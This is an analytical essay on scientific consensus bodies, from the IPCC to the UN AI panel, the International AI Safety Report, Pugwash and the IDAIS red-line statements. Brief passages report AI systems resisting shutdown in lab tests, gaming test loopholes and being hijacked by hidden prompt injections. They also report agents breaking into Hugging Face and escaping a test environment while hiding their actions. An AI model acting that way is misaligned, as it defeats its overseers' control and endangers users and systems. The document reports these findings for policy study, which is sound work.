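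John Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers rate 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About a third took a position on whether people were causing warming, and 97 per cent of those endorsed a human cause. The economist Richard Tol criticised the rating as unreliable, though he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause. Other critics objected that the 97 per cent excluded the two-thirds of abstracts with no position, but the lack of a position is weak evidence of doubt, since few scientists restate what their field takes for granted. A more serious problem is that many of the endorsing abstracts indicated only that people contribute to warming, without saying they cause most of it, so the 97 per cent supports a weaker claim than the IPCC's.

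Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 and discarded those not about climate. Only four of the remaining 2,718 rejected human-caused warming, a consensus of 99.85 per cent if papers with no stated position are counted as agreeing. Without those papers the figure is still above 99 per cent.

These counts don't show that the consensus is right. By Miller's tests, the better reasons to trust it are that physics, temperature records and ancient ice all support it, and that scientists from rival countries and with different funders accept it. Saudi Arabia also approved the 2021 sentence, which is hard to explain as convenience.

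### Whether consensus hides the extremes

*The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, argued that seeking agreement can lead scientists to play down the worst outcomes. Its main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. These figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because existing models could not reproduce it. The IPCC report stated this omission, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. The paper called for assessments to pay as much attention to what experts could not agree on as to what they agreed on, and to use evidence from past climates and individual experts' estimates where models failed.

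If nine experts expect half a metre of sea-level rise and one expects two, a report that gives only what all ten accept may lead a coastal engineer to build a wall too low. But giving every dissenter equal space would make the report useless, and a lone high estimate is often wrong. The IPCC has also overstated a risk. Its 2007 report on impacts included a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The error helped prompt an outside review of the IPCC's procedures in 2010.

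That year the IPCC told its authors to consider unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. Its 2013 report included some faster ice flow in its sea-level projections. For very high emissions, the 2021 report gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. The IPCC had low confidence in the larger figure but published it, much as Oppenheimer and his colleagues had asked.

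### Telling people that scientists agree

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, and some researchers hoped that correcting them would increase support for action. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, a second group also read that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message.

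The first message clearly improved people's estimates of the consensus. The average reader gave a higher figure than about 68 per cent of the control group. But it barely changed what people believed about climate change, and its effect on worry was small enough to be due to chance. Neither message directly increased support for public action. Telling people that scientists also see a crisis made no further difference.

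The messages worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, perhaps because they had more to learn about the consensus, and there was no sign of the backlash that some critics had feared. The participants were online volunteers who read one short message, and hearing the same thing for years might have a larger effect. Still, people can learn that scientists agree about the cause of warming without learning whether a carbon tax is worth paying.

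### Established facts and rising emissions

Bommasani credits the IPCC with changing international practice and materially improving climate outcomes. The IPCC's work did help make the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement possible, but the claim about climate outcomes is doubtful. According to the Global Carbon Project, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report, to about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. Emissions might have risen faster without the reports. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

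The gap between the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement comes from economics and treaty design, and better science would not have closed it. CFCs were a minor product for a few companies, while fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy and fund several governments. A country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost but shares the benefit with every other country, including those that cut nothing. The Montreal Protocol threatened countries that stayed out with trade restrictions and paid poorer members to comply, whereas the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

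Cheaper technology has since changed the costs and benefits of cutting emissions for many countries. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, mainly because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. No IPCC report required the subsidies or the factories, but German politicians would have had trouble justifying the subsidies if voters had not believed the scientists.

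## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two groups of experts now do for AI part of what the IPCC does for climate. Around a hundred experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and forty sit on a UN scientific panel. Both groups assess published research for governments and leave policy decisions to them. The Safety Report concentrates on risks, while the UN panel also assesses benefits. The panel's first report, in July 2026, is the closest thing so far to an official scientific statement of what AI is good for.

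### The report from the Bletchley Park summit

In November 2023, governments at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio led the work. The first full edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report, credited to 96 experts, appeared in January 2025, and the second appeared in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

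More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then reviewed a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments have less power over this report than over the IPCC, whose summaries their delegates approve line by line. They also commit themselves to less, since a government can nominate an adviser without accepting the text. According to the disclaimer, the report may not represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, or of Bengio.

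Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first edition. Twenty-nine, including China, did so for the second, but the United States declined to support it, as Bengio confirmed. Many academics at American universities still worked on the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. The report therefore lost little expertise when it lost the backing of the government with the most power over frontier developers.

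The contributors include people on both sides of the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell advised them. The writers sometimes deal with disagreement by describing the range of opinion. The first edition reported that some experts thought a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but took it seriously because the harm could be so great. In the second, Bengio and colleagues write that progress before 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Kapoor and Hinton can both accept that sentence, but an official deciding how much to spend on precautions learns little from it. The team also added more specific scenarios and forecasts to the second edition, using research by the Forecasting Research Institute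 and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments use the Dialogue to discuss policy and look for agreement.

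The consensus among governments lasted less than six months. In February 2026, when the Secretary-General proposed the 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Republic reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia were among the 117. Ukraine supported the panel but thought the Russian nominee might have a conflict of interest.

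Members serve in a personal capacity, so American scientists can take part despite their government's objection. Two of the 40 members are American, and others come from China, Russia, Iran and Israel. By Miller's standard this mix of countries is a strength, because national interest is unlikely to explain anything the members agree on.

The two bodies are not fully independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. When both bodies reach the same conclusion, that should count as stronger evidence than one report alone, but weaker than two independent reports.

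In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This is a reasonable rule for 40 people writing about everything from farming to cyberattacks, since a single objector could otherwise block any sentence. But the panel does not define "broad", which could mean 38 members or 25, and it does not identify the points that some members rejected. It also does not use calibrated language like the IPCC's, so readers have to look up the underlying studies to learn how firm a finding is. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's delegate had urged them to agree on how they would manage disagreements and to publish the procedure.

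The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters, so the panel's report does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting could leave weapons to a treaty, but there is no comparable treaty on military AI. Military and non-military AI are also hard to separate, because an army could use the same general-purpose models that the panel assesses.

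### What the panel says AI is good for

The panel's main claim about benefits is that AI built for a specific task is producing measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture. It adds that the gains depend on local conditions, adequate infrastructure and trained people.

In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The panel says the screening, combined with an existing care network that made sure patients received treatment, saved thousands of people from blindness. One of the two studies it cites measured the software's performance, which can establish that the software detects the disease but not how many patients would have gone blind without it.

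The evidence on education comes from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave them hints, and some without AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and students with the hints did 127 per cent better. But in a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The hints reduced this harm. The original study, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, did not find that students who got hints learned more than students without AI, yet the panel presents the trial under the heading "Thoughtfully designed AI tutoring for durable learning".

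The third example is food aid. AI systems combine weather data, satellite images and crop conditions to predict shortages, and aid agencies can then send cash before families start skipping meals or selling their possessions. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households helped this way eat more varied food and more regular meals. This is good evidence for sending aid early, but it does not isolate AI's contribution, since agencies can also forecast shortages by older methods.

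The executive summary sometimes claims more than the main text. The main text reports that automated laboratories searching for new materials produced data more than ten times as fast, but the summary says this of discovery itself. A laboratory can test ten times as many samples without finding ten times as many useful ones. The summary also gives a figure for new kinds of jobs but omits the main text's qualification that it applies only to the United States. The panel published less than five months after it was appointed, which may explain such mistakes.

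The panel also finds "meaningful benefits" in companion chatbots, alongside significant risks of dependency, manipulation and harm in a crisis. The benefits include short-term relief from loneliness, though the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible improvement in users' psychosocial health. The panel does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Experts from 37 countries were therefore able to agree that particular tools help particular people under stated conditions. They did not certify any use of AI as beneficial overall, which would have required weighing one group's gain against another's loss. This is close to the division of labour that Ernest Nagel wanted, with scientists reporting effects and others judging them. The panel does not always keep to this division, and it makes some defensible recommendations even though its mandate forbids it to prescribe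 policy. It writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and it argues against banning all access to generative AI for minors because a ban would conflict with useful applications in education and health care.

### Risks and open questions

Some of the risks in the report have already materialised. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Attackers made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts, by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

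The ability to find software bugs appears as both a benefit and a risk. Advanced AI models helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Criminals could use the same kind of model to find bugs that nobody has fixed.

The panel is also worried about a loss of control. AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel does not put a probability on a serious loss of control.

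It also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include four of the most important questions for policy:

| Subject | What the panel reports | What it cannot yet conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | AI makes people faster at well-defined tasks such as writing and coding | Whether these gains add up across a whole economy |
| Jobs | Employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect | What the overall effect on employment will be |
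| Biological misuse | AI is lowering the expertise that someone needs to develop dangerous biological agents | How large the risk is, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Governance | More than 40 types of instrument exist, from laws to company codes | How well they work |

Forecasters disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. One estimate is that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, and another is that it will raise gross domestic product by 5 to 7 per cent. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

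Whether AI as a whole is good for society depends on the answers to these questions. Most AI researchers in the University College London survey thought the benefits at least match the risks. The panel reviewed much more evidence than a survey respondent would and gave no such verdict. The researchers may be right, but their answer is an opinion about the future that the evidence does not yet establish.

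UN officials were less cautious than the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in a UN press release that the realities described in the report were now "independently verified". Guterres's advice fits the evidence on present harms such as abuse images, because more research on productivity would not affect the case for acting on them. Gill's phrase is misleading, because the panel reviewed existing studies and did not repeat them.

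The report came out on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, after the panel's next annual report.

### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

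The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It came out exactly two months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, which is very fast for an international scientific body, though the panel released it unedited.

The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. According to Bengio, all three were present together in a real system that summer.

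The panel accepts both common readings of the incident. Its "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other reading, which it calls graver, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing, a problem that better security alone would not solve. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

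The panel stated a common position on an event that divides the field, mainly by separating what happened from what might follow. But someone who accepts only the first reading would repair the test environments and continue, while someone who accepts the second would doubt that repairs are enough for more capable agents.

The Safety Report described much of the danger five months before the break-in. In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that AI models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests. At a summit in Delhi that month, Bengio said a key emerging risk was agents that work for long periods, hold credentials, use the internet and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face had both reviewed the Safety Report, but one of them still left its test environment open to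 this kind of risk.

### A proposal to form a consensus at NeurIPS

The two bodies mainly collect and weigh what other researchers have found. Bommasani, who also worked on the Safety Report, thinks it is the best evidence synthesis available and should stay that way. Each edition already takes more than a hundred people many months, so he does not want the same team to settle the field's disagreements as well. He considers the AI summits too political for that task. US Vice-President Kamala Harris told the 2023 summit that governments must address the full spectrum of AI risk, while her successor, J. D. Vance, told a 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

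He wants the NeurIPS conference to take on the work because it brings together more of the field than any other meeting, with over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. He proposes three inexpensive pilots. A standing working group would lead discussions throughout the year and report its conclusions at the conference. For one year, a special track would invite papers that help form a consensus, such as surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting studies. NeurIPS would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference.

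His two examples of suitable questions are technical. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful models by state-of-the-art methods, but researchers have not agreed which methods qualify. They also disagree about whether governments should decide which models to regulate based on the computing power used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and some researchers think such numbers are a poor guide to risk.

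Bommasani expects some readers to object that AI researchers are too divided to reach a consensus. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached one only through sustained effort. Researchers with opposite fears can still agree on what they need, such as better ways of measuring what AI systems do, and on how to reduce an uncertainty. For example, the 2025 Safety Report found wide agreement that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much it adds to existing risks, although experts disagreed about the size of that added risk.

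This reply works for the technical questions he chose. The comparison with climate science is weaker, because climate scientists needed more measurements as well as effort to become more confident. No working group can measure AI systems that nobody has built. Bommasani also deliberately avoids questions that depend on ideology, such as whether regulating AI now is a good idea. His method could help researchers agree on how to test a companion chatbot, but he does not claim that it could settle whether the chatbot is worth having.

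In a footnote added after the UN created its panel, he noted that its function was still unclear and that remarks by President Trump in September 2025 might jeopardize its role. The panel has survived American opposition so far, and it fills part of the gap he described. Its members had to agree on a text, whereas the Safety Report's contributors need not hold the views in theirs. The panel's text is therefore a consensus statement, but of only 40 people, about one for every 400 who attended NeurIPS in 2024. Governments appointed them, and other researchers had no vote. The panel is mandated to document agreement and disagreement in the field, but neither its report nor its brief shows how many AI researchers outside the panel accept the findings. Surveys like those Bommasani proposes could measure this at little cost.

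### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. The speed of AI development makes the dilemma worse. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, by the time an 18-month study is published, the newest systems can complete tasks about 6 to 23 times as long as the systems it examined could.

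Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding more evidence can be a tactic to delay regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for further research partly for this reason. A high standard of proof also favours the risks that are easiest to study, so governments may neglect the others. AI companies have an additional advantage because they control much of the evidence. The UN panel reports that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

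Tobacco and fossil fuels are convenient examples because both turned out to be harmful. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than scientists had feared, so the people who asked for evidence before regulation had a point. A company's interest in delay is a reason to check its arguments, but it does not show that they are wrong.

Casper and his colleagues want the first rules to produce more evidence, for instance by making companies document their systems, report incidents and give outside researchers access. This is a good way to reduce the dilemma, because such rules are useful whether the risks prove large or small. Governments can also make rules easy to change, as they did with the Montreal Protocol and the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA.

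California has taken this approach to some extent, and the Safety Report played a small part. In June 2025 an expert group convened at the governor's request published a report on frontier AI, which cited the Safety Report's first edition. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report. That September the state passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and legislators mentioned the expert group in the law's findings. The law might have passed without the Safety Report, and it made mandatory some of what leading companies were already doing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so.

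## Scientists from rival countries: Pugwash, the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Singapore Consensus

Governments appointed the members of the UN panel, but scientists from rival countries have also tried to reach agreements without an official mandate. Physicists have been doing this the longest. In 1939 a few of them tried to keep a discovery from Germany. After the war, physicists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss how to control the weapons that the discovery had made possible.

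### Keeping fission secret

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, the reaction might spread from atom to atom. If every split caused two more, about 80 steps would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium and destroy a city. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was looking for these neutrons, and suggested that physicists might keep such results out of the journals. He feared that Germany would build a bomb.

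The Paris group found the neutrons and published in *Nature* in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found them too, in separate experiments at Columbia University, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers back. Leading British physicists were willing to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie refused. According to the historian Spencer Weart, he thought the news was already getting out, and his group also cared about open science and credit for the discovery. The Americans then published as well. In April the Paris group estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days two Hamburg scientists wrote to the German army about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

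One laboratory ended the attempt by publishing, because the others would have lost the credit by waiting and still not kept the secret. By the summer of 1940 Germany had occupied Paris, and two of Joliot-Curie's colleagues had fled to Britain. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee under the US National Research Council, and journal editors sent it their papers on uranium. The committee asked authors to delay publication. It had no legal power, but the journals could enforce its requests, since a physicist could not get credit for an unpublished paper. The *Physical Review* received the first papers on plutonium in early 1941 and printed them in 1946.

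Secrecy may have slowed the German project. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. A German measurement showed much higher absorption, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. However, some German researchers suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army seems to have preferred heavy water partly because purer graphite was expensive. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans and the British had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were probably working on a bomb, and warned Stalin.

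### Pugwash and two treaties

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories, including Joliot-Curie, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Two years later 22 scientists, including Szilard and three from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came as individuals and talked in private, and the meetings became a regular series.

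The Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits them with influencing several treaties, including the 1963 partial test ban and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but does not explain how. The evidence of their influence is better for the 1972 treaty than for the test ban.

Negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but underground explosions are easy to confuse with earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors that neither side could tamper with unnoticed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December, offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans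 wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside. It did not cover underground tests or use the proposed detectors.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg explains the test ban almost entirely by the interests of governments. He sees it as part of a wider settlement between the great powers that also kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout had given both leaders other reasons to sign.

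The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the best case for the scientists' influence on missile defence policy in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which uses Soviet archives and interviews. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two American physicists argued that defences would worsen the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced at first, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still insisted to the Americans that defence was moral and attack was not. But some of the Soviet scientists, who had access to their leaders, came to agree with the American physicists, and in 1968 the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on defences.

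There are competing explanations. Henry Kissinger, who led much of the negotiation for President Nixon, thought that the Soviet Union agreed to limits because the United States was building its own missile defence. The historian James Cameron emphasises American politics. Congress was turning against missile defence, so Nixon had good reason to trade it away while he could. All three explanations may be partly right, since Kissinger and Cameron mainly explain why the two governments wanted a deal, while Evangelista explains how Soviet officials came to see defences as a danger.

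Evangelista also argues that Soviet scientists could have a large effect because power was so concentrated. They had trouble reaching the leaders, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. Soviet participants needed official permission to attend, so they were hardly independent, but their official connections made them worth talking to. The Americans had connections too. Jerome Wiesner attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

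### Four dialogues on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety deliberately attempt something similar for AI. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, most of them academics. The signatories asked governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits. They also wanted red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They thought AI developers should spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

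Participants at the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, agreed on five red lines, and Geoffrey Hinton was among those who signed the resulting statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without people's express approval and help. They also should not be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. No system should "unduly" increase its own power or "substantially" help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The last red line is that no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the others.

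These limits are more specific than the Asilomar AI Principles, though words such as "unduly" leave room for argument. Several also restrict what a system is capable of, regardless of what it actually does. Such limits are hard for general-purpose AI to meet, because a model that is good at finding software bugs can usually help exploit them too.

The signatories in Beijing included staff of Chinese companies, among them the chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but mentions no promises.

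In Venice that September, the signatories turned to enforcement. They wanted an international body to ensure that states adopted minimum precautions, including model registration and "tripwires", levels of capability that trigger stricter checks. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low. The signatories also asked for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its AI without seeing its secrets. The test-ban negotiators had faced the same problem, and the signatories hoped that software audits and special features on AI chips could do what the sealed detectors were meant to do.

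The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was mostly about deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", whereas earlier statements had treated loss of control as a future danger. They again called for verifiable red lines and safety checks by developers, and added a call for research on systems that are safe by design. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a researcher at Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun among the signatories. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but there is no obvious public record of it.

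No chief executive of a leading American AI company signed any of the four statements, and no serving US official seems to have either. The Chinese signatories were closer to their government. They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and staff of a state research institute that helps write Chinese AI standards. If Evangelista is right about the Soviet Union, these ties to government may matter more than the number of signatures. But the dialogues have no American participant as close to government as Wiesner was.

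### Whether anyone adopted the red lines

No government has enacted the five red lines into law. No major developer seems to have adopted them, and none has announced that it will spend a third of its research budget on safety. OpenAI made a smaller promise in July 2023, before the first dialogue. It committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the next year that the team doing this work never got close to that amount.

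The closest thing to adoption is a Chinese risk framework. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It covers most of the Beijing list, setting red lines and early-warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, among other dangers. The laboratory tested 18 leading models against these red lines and warning signs. Its director attended the Shanghai dialogue, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that co-wrote the framework, is led by a signatory. But the framework resembles those that Western companies had already published, so the laboratory might have written much the same document without the dialogues.

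The same month, the number of Chinese companies that had signed a set of voluntary safety commitments grew from 17 to 22. The commitments cover safety teams, testing and data security. They mention risks in "frontier fields" but do not define them. Concordia AI found the companies' accounts of their actions fairly generic.

Chinese leaders have said publicly that people must keep control of AI, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements. The statements are consistent with the dialogues, but the dialogues may not have influenced them. Premier Li Qiang argued for human control at a Shanghai conference days after the 2025 dialogue, but his main messages were very similar to those in his speech a year earlier.

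There is some evidence that unofficial talks affect official ones. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, lists the Ditchley and Beijing statements among the efforts that informed later government negotiations. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives a more specific example from a different set of talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts since 2019, and these meetings helped prepare the two governments' discussion of AI in Geneva in May 2024. The effect is modest, about what one would expect from Pugwash's record.

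The US government has rejected what the scientists asked for in Venice. According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, the head of its delegation told a summit in India in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States did sign that summit's main statement, however. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that seven months later, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting too, but AI agents had broken into several companies that summer, which is a more obvious reason for the talks than a two-year-old statement.

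### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is narrower. It covers which questions about AI safety its contributors agree researchers should study, and leaves policy aside. Singapore's government held the first meeting in April 2025, two months after a summit in Paris at which safety had fallen out of favour. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by staff of the Singapore agency behind the project, counts more than 100 experts from 11 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

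The second meeting, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They came from the same American companies as before, plus Microsoft, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University in China. Officials from Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea also contributed, but nobody from the US government is on the list. Everyone took part as an individual, so employers such as Huawei and OpenAI have not agreed to the document.

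The writers began with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents. They sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 and to all participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. They aimed to keep the points of "broad consensus", but did not define the phrase, hold a vote or record who disagreed. Readers can therefore see what the participants would accept but not what they argued about. The agreement is also less independent of the earlier ones than it looks, because eight of the 14 committee members had signed at least one of the dialogues' statements.

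The 2025 edition had three research areas: risk assessment, development and control. The 2026 edition has a fourth, societal resilience. For an AI agent that can attack computer networks, for example, risk assessment researchers would develop harder tests of what the agent can do, including tests that still work when it detects that it is being tested. Development researchers would look for ways to build the agent so that it behaves as intended and to confine it to a closed environment. Control covers ways to monitor the running agent and stop it. Societal resilience covers what the rest of society needs if these measures fail, such as faster repair of vulnerable software and shared reports of incidents. Bengio and colleagues added this area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

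A companion report sets out ten principles for organisations that build or use AI agents:

| Stage | Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | The agent gets only the access it needs for its task |
| Design | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| Design | Auditability | Records allow someone to reconstruct what it did |
| Testing | Validated deployment | Tests come before release, in realistic conditions |
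| Testing | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attempts to trick or hijack it |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents do not behave dangerously together |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Checks continue while the agent is working |
| Operation | Interruptibility | People can stop it safely |
| Operation | Legibility | People can understand what it is doing and why |
| Operation | Human oversight | A person remains responsible for important decisions |

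Most of these would be familiar to any computer security engineer, which probably made them easy to accept. The contributors admit that some are much better developed than others, and that groups of agents are still being researched. The report came out in July 2026, the same month that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment together.

### Whether rivals can share safety research

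The contributors mainly argue that rivals can cooperate on safety because it benefits all of them "at little to no competitive cost". An accident anywhere can harm people in other countries and turn the public against the whole industry. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in either company's aircraft. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1962, when its officials publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy the idea.

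The argument holds when a company gains more from preventing an accident at a rival than it loses by helping that rival compete. The race described earlier is different, because there each company does better by going faster whatever the others do. If a company loses almost nothing by sharing, it should share even when its rivals do not.

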